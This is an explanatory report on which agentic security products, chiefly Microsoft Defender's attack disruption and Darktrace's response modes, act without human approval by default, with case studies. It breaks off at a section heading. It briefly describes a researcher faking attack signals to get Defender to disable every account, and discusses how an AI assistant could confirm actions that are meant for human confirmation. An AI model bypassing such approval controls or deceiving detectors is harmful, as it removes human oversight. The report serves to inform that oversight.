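# What agentic security products do without approval: default settings from 2024 to 2026

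## How security software came to act, and what a default setting decides

Agentic security products are software that investigates signs of a cyberattack and can respond by cutting a computer off from the network, disabling an account, closing an alert or changing a configuration. Some do so from the day a customer installs them. Others stay inactive until an administrator switches them on, or prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. A few settings largely determine this behavior, and the vendor chooses their defaults.

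The usual buyer of agentic security software is a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Monitoring tools send the team an alert when something looks wrong, and most teams receive far more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study that put the load at 4,484 alerts a day, roughly one every twenty seconds, and found that teams ignored 67% of them. In February 2026 Microsoft said that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated. The figures differ, and Microsoft sells a remedy, but by either figure teams leave a large share of alerts uninvestigated.

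### From alert to repair

An alert that somebody picks up goes through a fairly standard sequence. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The first step is detection, in which tools monitor networks, computers and accounts and report anomalies. The 
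next is triage, in which the team decides whether the alert is a real attack or a false alarm, and how urgent it is. If the attack is real, the team contains it, for example by quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. The team then removes the cause by deleting the malware or closing the hole that let the attacker in. Nelson and colleagues call this eradication, and vendors more often call it remediation. The last step is recovery, such as restoring files from clean backups.

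The line between containment and remediation is unclear. Nelson and colleagues list disabling a breached account under eradication, while Microsoft groups it with isolating a computer, as a way to stop an attack in progress. When deciding whether an action needs approval, the more useful test is whether someone can undo it. Disabling an account passes that test because an administrator can re-enable it.

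Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations "consider" configuring their tools to perform some containment and eradication automatically, and they do not insist that a person start any of these steps. They use stronger wording to recommend that organizations let incident handlers choose actions manually, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them.

Several kinds of product divide the work. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do, and can isolate the machine. Network products watch traffic between machines and can block connections. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources and raises alerts based on them. Extended detection and response (XDR) combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud services, so a strange login to someone's account and a strange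 file on their laptop appear as one case. XDR can also act on what it detects.

The playbook tool, called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), connects to the other tools and sends them commands. A playbook is a stored sequence of response steps that runs when set conditions are met. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives the example of isolating the source of an event in the network.

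### Three generations of automation

The oldest kind of automatic response follows fixed rules. For example, an engineer decides in advance that if the mail filter reports a known malicious attachment, the software should delete the message from every inbox and open a ticket. Mohsin and colleagues write that such rules often fail against attack patterns their writers did not foresee. Ordinary work can also trigger them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular user behavior for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. The agency lists security professionals, platform engineers, developers and lawyers among the staff needed to set one up properly, and considers these tools usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team.

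In the second generation, a machine-learning model takes over detection, but the response stays fixed. The model learns from past data what normal activity or an attack looks like, and scores new activity against that. When the score passes a threshold, the software takes an action from a short preset list. Attack disruption, the Microsoft Defender feature that contains devices and accounts during an attack, belongs to this generation. *The agentic SOC*, a 2026 Microsoft blog post, describes controls of this type as "deterministic, policy-bound" and says they work "without deliberation or creativity".

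The third generation consists of agents built on language models. Such an agent starts from a goal, such as finding out whether an account is compromised, and the model chooses each step based on the result of the last. It might query the login records, look up the address, check whether the account has begun forwarding its mail, and then propose disabling it. Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched Cortex AgentiX, a product of this kind, as the next generation of its playbook product XSOAR, and contrasted agents that "dynamically plan, reason and execute" with "rigid playbooks". The company says it trained AgentiX on 1.2 billion executions of playbooks, the first generation of these tools.

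An agent that plans its own response may still be limited to a fixed set of actions. *AgentSOC* (2026), a research design, combines actions such as revoking a session, restricting privileges, requiring a second login factor or only monitoring to suit each case. A policy check then sends plans with a high projected impact to analysts and lets the others run automatically, starting with a dry run.

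Vendors call all of this autonomous or agentic. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that attack disruption "autonomously stops attacks in progress", and *The agentic SOC* covers both those preset controls and the language-model agents that work on top of them. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, uses "autonomous" for the language-model agents. Playbooks get the label too, as when Techzine described AgentiX as SOAR "in a new, agentic guise".

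Researchers have tried to distinguish automation from autonomy. *CAI Fluency* (2025) defines automation as executing predefined tasks and autonomy as adapting to situations that nobody programmed. Attack disruption is automation by that definition. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the engineering scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full autonomy, and places most real systems in the middle. That placement is probably out of date, since it was made in June 2025, four months before AgentiX.

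A customer cannot rely on this distinction alone to judge how much a product does without permission. A crude rule that disables the finance director's account at night does more without permission than a sophisticated agent that only writes a summary. Products in the newest group differ widely in this respect. Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne of the research firm Gartner surveyed "AI SOC agents" in an October 2025 note that Sangfor, a security vendor, republished. They found uses ranging from triage and report writing to recommending a response, and some products that also send the commands to other systems. They called the claimed benefits "mostly unproven" at that point.

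### Two questions and a login at 3 a.m.

What a product will do unasked depends on whether the feature is on when the customer receives it and, once it is on, whether each action needs approval. A buyer cannot tell this from the product's generation.

A feature is on by default if it becomes active as soon as the customer has licensed and deployed the product, with no further decision. It is opt-in if it stays inactive until an administrator switches it on or sets it up. Per-action approval means a person must accept each proposed action before it runs, as in Darktrace's human confirmation mode. An administrator can also give standing approval, approving a whole class of actions once, in advance.

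Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 3:00 a.m. with the right password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The detector flags the session within a minute, but nobody is on shift.

| Feature as delivered | Approval for each action | What has happened by 3:05 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Not needed | The product has ended the session and disabled the account. The team will read about it in the morning. |
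| On by default | Needed | The product has collected the evidence and proposed disabling the account. The proposal is waiting, and the visitor is still signed in. |
| Opt-in | Not needed | If an administrator switched the feature on last month, the product has disabled the account. If nobody did, there is an alert in the queue and the visitor is still signed in. |
| Opt-in | Needed | The visitor is still signed in. The queue holds a proposal if an administrator switched the feature on, and a bare alert if not. |

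Only a feature that is on by default and needs no approval can remove the visitor without anyone at the company deciding to. If the visitor is actually the clerk, catching up on work while on holiday, the same feature locks her out without anyone having chosen to do so.

Five minutes is long enough for the software to act in the automatic cases. In Microsoft's example of a stolen credential, the software locks the account and isolates the device "within seconds", and Microsoft says it takes three minutes on average to disrupt attacks like ransomware. These are the vendor's own figures. A 3 a.m. attack is also realistic. Sophos (2026), another security vendor, reports that attackers deploy 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours, and that an attacker who has got in needs 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server, which manages an organization's accounts and permissions. At that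 pace, an attacker who got in at 3 a.m. would reach the server at about 6:24, quite possibly before the day shift has opened the queue and found the proposal.

Administrators can change a default setting, so its effect depends on how many customers keep it. Microsoft's "security defaults" provide some evidence from a related kind of setting. Microsoft introduced this basic package, which includes a second proof of identity at login, for new customers of its cloud in October 2019. By May 2022 it counted more than 30 million organizations under these defaults and wrote that "most tenants [customer accounts] simply leave it on". On an undated page, Microsoft puts the share at 94% among 20 million customers on free plans. But many of the organizations that the package was meant for have no IT team. A company that buys a response product for its SOC has staff whose job includes managing its settings,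 so the share that keeps a default for automatic containment is probably lower.

### Actions in order of consequence

The risk of acting without approval depends on the action. Reading data carries the least risk. A query over login records changes nothing, although it may expose private material to the tool.

Labelling or closing an alert changes only a record, and an analyst can reopen it, but a mistake is easy to miss. When a product wrongly isolates a laptop from the network, the owner calls to report it. If it labels a real attack a false alarm, analysts may never look at the alert again.

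Reversible containment, such as isolating a device or disabling an account, interrupts someone's work immediately. An administrator can lift the measure but cannot undo the downtime it caused. The highest level of action is lasting change, which includes deleting files, installing patches and rewriting an access policy. The boundary between containment and lasting change is unclear, because containment can remain in place after it is no longer needed. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to consider how long each measure should last, and their examples range from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent solution.

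Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has published an ordering of this kind in its Agentic AI Lens, a guide for customers who build agents of any sort. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions, which the agent simply takes.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is made aware.
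- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions, which need explicit human approval.

Reading a log clearly belongs in the first tier and deleting data in the last. Containment, such as disabling the clerk's account, is harder to place. Under the three tiers, it could plausibly go ahead with a notice to the operator. But *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the same AWS Lens, sets a stricter baseline that lets read-only operations run freely and requires one reviewer for even a low-risk write. Disabling the account is a write, so under that baseline it would wait for review.

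AWS does not want a person to review every action, warning that reviewers who do so end up rubber-stamping. It therefore allows standing approval, which it calls a "persistent trust grant". Each grant must cover a specific command, kind of parameter or resource, and someone must be able to revoke it. AWS advises against issuing any wildcard grants, which cover all future operations of a type without limits and, in its view, "effectively" remove human oversight from that whole class.

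When no reviewer answers in time, AWS recommends a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". Blocking is safe for an agent about to send a payment, but it fits security products badly, because stopping an agent from disabling a stolen account leaves the intruder signed in. This is the main argument for letting containment run without approval. It applies much less to remediation, since installing a patch or deleting a file can usually wait once the attacker is shut out.

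### What public documents can show

Outsiders know these settings mostly from vendors' documentation, which vendors keep revising. AWS first published its Generative AI Lens, a related guide, on April 15, 2025. According to AWS's *Document revisions* (2025), a new version with a section on agentic AI followed on November 19. The two Agentic AI Lens pages are undated. A statement about a default therefore applies as of the date on its source page, if the page has one, and the setting may have changed since.

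A default setting may apply to only some customers. Microsoft first applied its security defaults to new tenants, so two companies using the same service could have different settings because one had signed up earlier.

Vendors also leave the default setting out of their public pages. Palo Alto Networks' announcement of AgentiX says customers can "require human-in-the-loop approval for impactful actions", but not whether that requirement is on at delivery or which actions count as impactful. The answer may be in a manual, but some vendors keep their manuals behind a customer login. A default that no public page states is undocumented, which does not mean the setting is off. Even a complete manual describes the product as shipped and does not show how many customers have changed the setting since.

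## Containment that is on by default: Microsoft Defender

Attack disruption in Microsoft Defender is on by default and acts without approval. At a company with the required components installed, it could have locked the intruder out of the payroll clerk's account by 3:05 a.m. with nobody on shift. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) listed this as the default in May 2024, and a November 2026 post on Microsoft's *defender news* page confirms it.

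Attack disruption comes with more than a dozen subscriptions, from Microsoft 365 E5 to Defender for Business, the small-company edition. Its responses depend on which Defender products the customer has deployed and how they are set up, so it can be on and still not respond to a particular attack. It can contain a device only if the customer has deployed Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product. To respond to email fraud, it needs mailboxes in Exchange Online with auditing switched on, and the customer must connect Office 365 to Defender with every box in the connector ticked. Microsoft warned in June 2026 that if boxes are left unticked, the feature may work only in part or be unable to act at all.

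### From alerts to an action

Defender first combines related signals into a single incident. If the clerk's account signs in from a new country, sets up a rule that hides incoming mail, and then tries to open shared folders on six servers, Defender can treat these events as one attack. It then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker is using to spread. Unlike a playbook, this doesn't require the customer to write rules. In June 2026 Microsoft listed graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the system's components. These models improve detection and the choice among the preset actions.

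Defender acts only when the evidence passes a confidence threshold, which Microsoft puts at 99% or higher for containment, based on production data. This figure is the detectors' precision, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 cases they flag as attacks should be real. It does not count attacks the detectors miss. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them gradually, and its experts keep reviewing what the detectors flag.

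In November 2026 Microsoft counted about 68,000 disrupted attacks a month. If 1% of those were mistakes, there would be about 680 wrongful disruptions a month across all customers. The real number could be much lower, since the 99% threshold is a minimum, but trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) notes that Microsoft has not published a false-positive rate for its customers as a whole. The threshold also offers limited protection against deliberate deception. A SANS Institute paper, summarized in daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, describes how its author faked attack signals and got Defender to disable every account in a directory.

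Once the evidence passes the threshold, Defender selects an action and sends it to the product that can carry it out. It tags the incident "Attack Disruption", adds a yellow banner, and records the action in the Action center, a log in the Defender portal. Staff who have subscribed to incident notifications also receive an email, according to Microsoft. A team that has not set up these notifications may not learn of the action until it next opens the portal.

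To release a device or account, an analyst selects it on the incident page and lifts the measure. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because the attacker could otherwise resume the attack. The Action center lists past actions without showing which are still in force, a problem for large companies with many incidents. In April 2026 Microsoft added a preview of a status column that marks measures as active or inactive.

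### What each action cuts off

Defender can contain a device or isolate it. When it contains a device, the other computers enrolled in Defender for Endpoint block all traffic to and from it. The device needs no Defender software, so containment also works on a visitor's laptop or a machine that the IT department has forgotten. Isolation runs on the compromised device itself, which drops nearly every connection except the one to Microsoft's security services. trackr.live gives the example of a hacked laptop in a coffee shop. Isolation cuts it off immediately, but containment has no effect until the laptop is back among enrolled computers.

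The details in this table come from Microsoft's overview and setup instructions, both from June 2026, and its *Take response actions on a device*, from May 2026.

| Action | What it cuts off | What it needs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Traffic between the device and all enrolled computers | Enrolled Windows computers around it, and device discovery at its "standard" setting | No documented expiry; an operator releases it |
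| Contain user | The account's network logons, remote sessions and file access on enrolled computers | A recent enough Defender agent on those computers | Automatically within five days, or earlier by hand |
| Disable account | Sign-ins with the account | For Active Directory accounts, a Defender for Identity sensor on the domain controller | No documented expiry; an administrator re-enables it |
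| Block IP address | Traffic between the address and enrolled computers | An address linked to a device that Defender has not discovered or enrolled | No documented expiry; an operator undoes it |
| Isolate device | Nearly all of the device's own traffic | An enrolled workstation | Automatically after a set time, or earlier by hand |

When Defender contains a user, the account stays enabled, but enrolled computers block it from using the protocols that attackers use to move between machines, and they end any remote sessions it already has open. In one case that Microsoft published in October 2023, attackers tried to encrypt a company's computers over the network about half an hour into the attack, from a device without Defender. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the enrolled computers rejected the attempt. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen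 accounts, and Defender contained those too.

Analysts cannot contain a user themselves. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender can automatically contain compromised user accounts* reported at the launch that only the automatic system could do so, and this was still true in May 2026. A person has to release a contained user, and Microsoft says that person needs the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a customer's account, which Microsoft advises reserving for emergencies. A junior analyst on the night shift may well be unable to release a wrongly contained colleague.

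When Defender enforces user containment on a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory, it also changes the group policy that covers all domain controllers, and the servers synchronize the change. Releasing the user reverses the change and starts another synchronization. Microsoft calls this expected behavior, though it may set off alerts at a company that monitors its policies for tampering.

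Disabling an account goes further, because it also blocks sign-ins to services outside the enrolled computers. For an account in Active Directory, Defender sends the command through a domain controller, by default using that server's LocalSystem account. If the company copies its accounts to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, Defender disables the account there as well. For an account that exists only in Entra ID, Defender uses an application that Microsoft manages, and the customer does not need Defender for Identity. Microsoft warns that scripts that regularly check whether every current employee has an active account could re-enable a stolen account during an attack.

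Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic on domain controllers and the servers that assign and look up network addresses, because companies cannot do without them. Cutting off a domain controller could stop everyone from logging in, which might do more damage than the attacker. Sharon (2025) announced this limited blocking in *Automatic attack disruption* in April 2025, together with the blocking of IP addresses.

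Automatic isolation applies only to workstations, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by trackr.live. If an administrator has already listed programs or destinations that should stay reachable when an analyst isolates a device, automatic isolation follows the same list. A long list leaves an attacker more ways to communicate. Microsoft describes two risks of isolation in general: a device that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses contact with Defender's cloud service, and one behind a web proxy may fail to recover. Isolation lifts automatically after a defined window, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, but neither the coverage nor Microsoft's overview gives the length of that window.

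### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft describes almost second by second an automatic isolation in 2026 at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. QNET had attack disruption turned on. Between 08:30 and 09:22 a user opened a malicious file, probably from an email or a browser download. The file started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse to run scripts, and mshta.exe fetched more code from the attacker's server.

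That code ran at 09:23:20, and two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02, Defender had correlated the alerts and chosen to isolate the computer. It had found malicious code running on one computer, under the user's account, with no sign of spread. Containing the user instead would have left the code running and able to contact the attacker. Defender started the isolation command at 09:25:16, and by 09:25:28 the computer could reach only Defender. The whole sequence took 128 seconds, including 102 to correlate the evidence and choose an action. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity, and the computer was already isolated when the analyst picked up the incident.

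This is Microsoft's own account, published to promote a new feature, and it measures the response time from the first alert. The user had opened the file at least 80 seconds, and possibly almost an hour, before that. Microsoft also argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal credentials, which is plausible but impossible to check. The case does show that the software can isolate a workstation before most on-call analysts would have opened the alert. The response was slow by Microsoft's more recent figures. In November 2026, Microsoft put the average time to stop ransomware at 30 seconds, down from the three minutes it gave a year earlier.

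### One setting with two effects

Administrators can sort their computers into device groups and give each group an automation level. The level governs two features that are easy to confuse: attack disruption and an older one called automated investigation and remediation, which examines a computer after an alert and cleans up malicious files.

The investigation starts with the files or programs named in the alert and extends to related processes, services and registry keys, which hold Windows settings. Defender labels each item malicious, suspicious or clean, and prepares an action, such as removing a file, for each malicious one. The automation level determines whether that action runs immediately or waits for a person to approve it. According to a 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation, automated investigation is on by default and can no longer be turned off in the product's advanced settings.

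| Automation level | Clean-up of files | Attack disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Runs without approval | Acts without approval |
| Semi, core folders | Waits for approval only in system folders such as Windows | Acts without approval |
| Semi, non-temp folders | Runs without approval only in temporary and download folders | Acts without approval |
| Semi, all folders | Always waits for approval | Acts without approval |
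| No automated response | Does not run | Leaves devices in the group alone |

Microsoft recommends Full. If an administrator chooses Semi so that a person will approve every response, that approval applies only to the clean-up of files. In June 2026 Microsoft stated that Semi "allows triggering of automatic attack disruption without the need for manual approval". This is easy to miss, because Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, from April 2026, describes the strictest Semi level with the words "All remediation actions require approval". Only "no automated response" exempts a group of devices from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation for them.

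A customer's default automation level depends on when it signed up. According to a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, Full is the default for Defender for Endpoint customers who signed up on or after August 16, 2020 and have not defined any device groups. Older customers without device groups start at the Semi level that requires approval for all folders. Defender for Business customers are on Full and cannot change it. Attack disruption acts at both defaults, so the signup date affects only file clean-up.

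Microsoft has also changed the setting for existing customers. Cohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, announced that customers who had opted in to preview features would move from Semi to Full automatically from February 16, 2021. Levels they had set themselves for device groups would not change. To justify the move, Cohen wrote that Full customers had removed 40% more high-confidence malware over the past year than customers at lower levels. This is weak evidence that Full is safer, because the software is bound to remove more when nobody has to approve the removal, and the comparison leaves out wrongly deleted files. The figure is also old, although the 2024 documentation still attributed it to "the past year".

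At the Semi levels, a proposed action expires after seven days, and Defender then treats it as rejected. Everywan pointed this out in an August 2026 blog post for mid-sized companies. A firm that bought the product before August 2020 and never defined device groups may have proposals expiring every week without anyone noticing. In these cases, Defender does not remove the malware it has found.

Microsoft is phasing out automated investigation as a separate feature. In a July 2026 notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) said that analysts would no longer be able to start an investigation by hand, and that playbooks that start one would stop working after September 1. Detection and response would instead run automatically as part of the always-on antivirus. Microsoft presented the change as less work for customers. For customers at a Semi level, it could also mean that fewer actions wait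 for their approval, though the levels were still in the documentation when Everywan checked in August.

### Keeping some assets out of reach

An administrator can exclude user accounts, IP addresses and device groups from attack disruption. Microsoft advises against this, saying that every exclusion weakens protection. The lists are separate, so a finance director whose laptop is in an excluded device group can still lose access to her account unless the account is also excluded.

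Account exclusions apply only to attack disruption, according to a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*. They do not cover responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules that the customer writes. A custom rule that disables any account showing a certain pattern can therefore disable an excluded account.

As of April 2026, a customer who wants to opt out of attack disruption completely has to open a support case and briefly explain why. Microsoft then stops the automatic actions but continues to send the alerts. In an undated thread on Microsoft's forum, a customer called mtcsb had found only a list for selecting users one at a time, and asked how to stop all automated actions on accounts or at least exclude accounts in bulk. Another user replied that, in their experience, attack disruption had seldom triggered and had been justified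 every time.

Selective Response Actions, a newer option, takes effect earlier, when a company enrolls a device. It lets the company limit which high-impact measures Defender may apply to its most sensitive systems. Microsoft released it in preview in May 2026 and made it generally available the following month.

### Acting on accounts that nobody has attacked yet

In November 2025 Microsoft extended attack disruption to devices and accounts that show no sign of compromise. Once Defender has contained something, the new feature, predictive shielding, estimates where the attacker will go next. It places the attack on a map of the company's devices, accounts, permissions and known weaknesses, and marks everything the attacker could reach from there. It then ranks the possible routes using the past behavior of similar attackers. Microsoft says this can narrow tens of thousands of routes to a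 few.

Defender then closes off these routes in three ways, which Microsoft described in June 2026:

- **Proactive user containment** restricts accounts whose passwords the attacker has probably been able to obtain. It is milder than ordinary user containment, since it blocks new sessions and leaves existing ones open.
- **Group policy hardening** temporarily stops high-risk computers from accepting new group policies, the settings that administrators distribute from a central server.
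- **Safe mode hardening** prevents a computer from restarting in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that attackers use to get around security software.

Microsoft says the confidence principles behind attack disruption apply here too, but a prediction is harder to check than a detection. When Defender contains a stolen account, an analyst can look for traces of the theft afterwards. If it restricts an account that the attacker has not touched, and no attack on that account follows, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary. The hardening also stops legitimate policy changes by the customer's administrators from reaching the affected computers until Defender lifts it.

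In March 2026 Microsoft published a ransomware case in which both features acted. The target was an educational institution with more than 2,000 enrolled devices and 11 domain controllers. The attacker started from a device without Defender and already held an administrator account for the whole domain. On the first day the attacker explored the network, which raised alerts. On the second day they obtained the credentials of several more privileged accounts and began to move between machines. Attack disruption then acted against five accounts, which blocked thousands of login and access attempts.

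That slowed the attacker but did not end the attack. On the fifth day the attacker returned with other privileged accounts and created a group policy that switched off key Defender protections. This set off an alert, and predictive shielding began to block new group policies on the computers within the attacker's reach. About 85% of the devices escaped the tampering. Roughly ten minutes later the attacker created another policy to distribute the ransomware, but no computers were encrypted that way. Meanwhile, the attacker was also encrypting machines directly over the network. Defender disrupted more than a dozen further accounts and devices before that encryption stopped.

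Microsoft reports that about 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt were fully protected, but does not say how many were not. It also writes that 700 devices "were saved from encryption", which at 97% would put the losses at roughly 20. More tellingly, the attacker still had working administrator accounts three days after the first round of containment, when the second began. Attack disruption leaves people to investigate and remove the attacker. The automatic response gave the institution's staff three days to do this, but Microsoft does not describe what they did in that time.

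### How the list of actions grew

Attack disruption can do much more today than when it first appeared. In June 2022 the only related action was manual. An analyst could contain a device from the inventory page, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft Defender now isolates hacked, unmanaged Windows devices* (2022). Microsoft announced the automatic version later that year and extended the preview to email fraud in early 2023, in a post that D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* reproduces. Microsoft expanded attack disruption to endpoints in October 2023, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported, and this added user containment.

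The table shows whether customers who already had the feature had to make a new decision before each addition could act. The release stages date from May or June 2026, except those for the November 2026 additions.

| Added | Action | Release stage | New decision needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Contain devices and disable accounts automatically | General release for accounts in Active Directory and Entra ID | No, as of May 2024 |
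| October 2023 | Contain user | General release | No |
| By October 2024 | Lock users of SAP business software | Not established | Yes |
| April 2025 | Block IP addresses | Preview | Apparently not |
| April 2025 | Partially contain critical servers | General release | Apparently not |
| November 2025 | Harden group policy and safe mode | Preview | Apparently not |
| November 2025 | Act on Okta and AWS accounts | Preview | Yes |
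| March 2026 | Contain users proactively | General release | Apparently not |
| May 2026 | Isolate device | Preview | Probably not |
| November 2026 | Disable GitHub accounts and end their sessions | Not stated | Not stated |

User containment is the best-documented case, because OODA Loop's *Microsoft Defender can automatically contain compromised user accounts* described it as on by default at launch. The evidence for the 2025 additions is indirect. Sharon explained how to exclude addresses from blocking but gave no step for turning the blocking on. Microsoft writes that Defender applies the hardening measures automatically, and it provides a control for turning them off.

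Whether device isolation is on by default matters more than it does for the other device actions, because isolation interrupts a person's work more abruptly. In 2026 trackr.live wrote that the preview is on by default for customers who meet the requirements, but it inferred this from how Microsoft usually releases such features. The QNET case is consistent with that claim, since the company had attack disruption on and the isolation ran without anyone starting it, but QNET may have agreed to try the preview. In June 2026 Microsoft listed isolation among the automatic actions but did not say whether it is on by default.

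Customers must opt in to most of Defender's actions outside Microsoft's own products. To let Defender act on accounts at Okta, a login provider, or at AWS, a customer must connect the service through Microsoft Sentinel, the company's SIEM product, and then enable the actions. The SAP action was similar in October 2024, when Microsoft described it as something to deploy with Sentinel's SAP package. Defender's action on GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, may not require customers to opt in. When Microsoft announced in November 2026 that Defender could disable compromised GitHub accounts, it gave neither a release stage nor a default. That month it also introduced vulnerability shielding, which temporarily protects unpatched systems, as a preview that is on by default.

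A feature can therefore be on while it is still in preview. Microsoft warns in its documentation that preview features may change substantially and come without any warranty, yet the blocking of IP addresses was still in preview in June 2026, 14 months after its announcement, and had run automatically throughout. When a company accepted attack disruption in 2023, the software could contain devices and users and disable accounts. By mid-2026, without making any further decision, that company probably had software that could also isolate its laptops and hold back its administrators' policy changes.

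## Autonomous network response: Darktrace and its competitors

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that can cut connections, quarantine computers and disable accounts when no staff are on duty. Attack disruption in Microsoft Defender is similar in this respect, but Microsoft publishes its default setting. Darktrace's public pages describe an autonomous mode and a mode that requires approval for each action, but do not state which one a new customer gets. The network products from Vectra AI, Cisco, Fortinet and ExtraHop are easier to check because their documentation shows what a customer has to set up before automatic blocking can work.

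### From normal behavior to a blocked connection

Darktrace's software learns how each device and account in an organization normally behaves, then looks for departures from that pattern, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of attack. A Darktrace post from October 2026 gives the examples of a program contacting an unfamiliar destination and an account doing something it has never done before.

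Unusual behavior is often innocent, such as when someone in purchasing downloads a catalog from a new supplier. Defender acts only at high confidence, while Darktrace starts with a small action and escalates if the behavior continues or gets worse. An undated article in IT Brief New Zealand describes Darktrace's approach as starting "with a light touch".

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes, step by step, a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer. The product, then called Antigena, was in human confirmation mode and the security team did not react in time, so Antigena proposed the responses in this table but did not carry them out.

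| What the attacker did | What Darktrace proposed |
|---|---|
| Downloaded a program from a server that no other device had ever contacted | Block connections to that address and port |
| Contacted the same server again from the infected device | Block all outgoing traffic from the device |
| Copied a remote administration tool to 38 other devices | Hold the device to its normal behavior, then block all its outgoing connections |
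| Encrypted files from at least 40 devices | Quarantine the devices completely |

Darktrace's proposals followed the device's activity and did not become steadily stricter. After the second step, the device went quiet for four days. When the attacker began to spread through the network, Darktrace proposed a milder measure at 08:03 and a full block of outgoing traffic at 08:43.

Holding a device to its normal behavior is the most distinctive of these measures. The infected computer can still do whatever it usually does, such as reach the payroll server, but it can't start copying files to 38 machines it has never written to. A mistake therefore does less harm than with Defender's device isolation, though it still stops legitimate work that the device hasn't done before.

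Darktrace can interrupt a connection itself or pass the command to a firewall or an endpoint product. Outside the network, it can log a user out of a cloud account, end all sessions or disable the account. It can also hold an email or put a link in it behind a warning page.

### Two modes and no published default

In autonomous mode, these actions run as soon as the software selects them. In human confirmation mode, a person must approve each one first. Customers can also leave the response off or turn it on for only part of the business. Darktrace lets them limit autonomous action by time of day, device or type of event. For example, a company could require approval during office hours and let the software act alone at night. The software could then respond immediately to the 3 a.m. login to the payroll clerk's account, but daytime staff would not be blocked without approval.

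No public Darktrace page states the default mode for a new deployment. Darktrace's landing page *Autonomous Response Overview* advertises a data sheet on how the product contains attacks "without waiting for a human" but does not mention a starting mode. In 2019, Heinemeyer called human confirmation "a starter mode", which could mean either that Darktrace delivered the product in that mode or that it advised customers to start with it.

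The other evidence suggests that the customer chooses. IT Brief New Zealand reports that many organizations "initially set it" to human confirmation. In *Keep the car running*, an undated Darktrace customer story, the motoring club AAA Washington says it started Antigena in human confirmation mode because the club was "naturally risk-averse". Neither source covers what happens if a customer makes no choice. A buyer would have to ask Darktrace or check the setting on the delivered system.

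The word "default" can also mislead. Ison and Traill (2025), in *Beyond MFA*, write that Darktrace's email product would have held a batch of malicious messages if the customer "had enabled default" rules against data loss. "Default" here means that Darktrace supplies the rules ready-made, but that customer still had to turn them on.

In November 2026, Darktrace gave customers another way to handle these proposals by releasing a server that lets AI assistants such as chatbots query its products and operate some of their controls. For network response, the server's published list of tools includes one that summarizes active and pending actions. For Secure AI, a separate Darktrace product that monitors how staff use generative AI, the assistant can also confirm, extend, clear or reactivate a response.

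A language model could therefore confirm actions that the human mode requires a person to confirm. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions, and in its example the assistant proposes a step and the analyst decides. Darktrace also offers a read-only connection that hides the tools that change data. Whether a person approves each action depends on both the mode set in Darktrace and how the customer connects and instructs the assistant.

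### What happened under each setting

Darktrace's analysts regularly publish accounts of attacks on customers, and several accounts mention the response setting. Darktrace chooses which cases to publish, and none of those below involves a computer that it blocked by mistake. A customer's cautious setting is also a convenient explanation for Darktrace when an attack succeeds. The accounts are good evidence that customers use these settings, but weaker evidence of what another setting would have achieved.

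In May and June 2022, an attacker stole more than 300 GB from a financial institution in the Middle East that had set Darktrace's autonomous response to human confirmation mode. Darktrace writes that this made the reaction slower than it would have been in autonomous mode. That is very likely true, but approval was only part of the problem, because nobody seems to have been reading the proposed actions. The theft went on for weeks, and the institution became fully aware of it only after asking Darktrace's analysts about a related alert. Its staff could then use the response feature to quarantine devices by hand.

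The second case comes from a July 2024 post about the Qilin ransomware group. In April 2023 attackers took around 30 GB from a manufacturer in the Asia-Pacific region and left ransom notes. Over two days, Darktrace had detected scanning and attempts to spread, but its response feature was not active at all. The post does not say whether the customer had switched it off, never switched it on or not bought it.

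#### A stolen login during a trial

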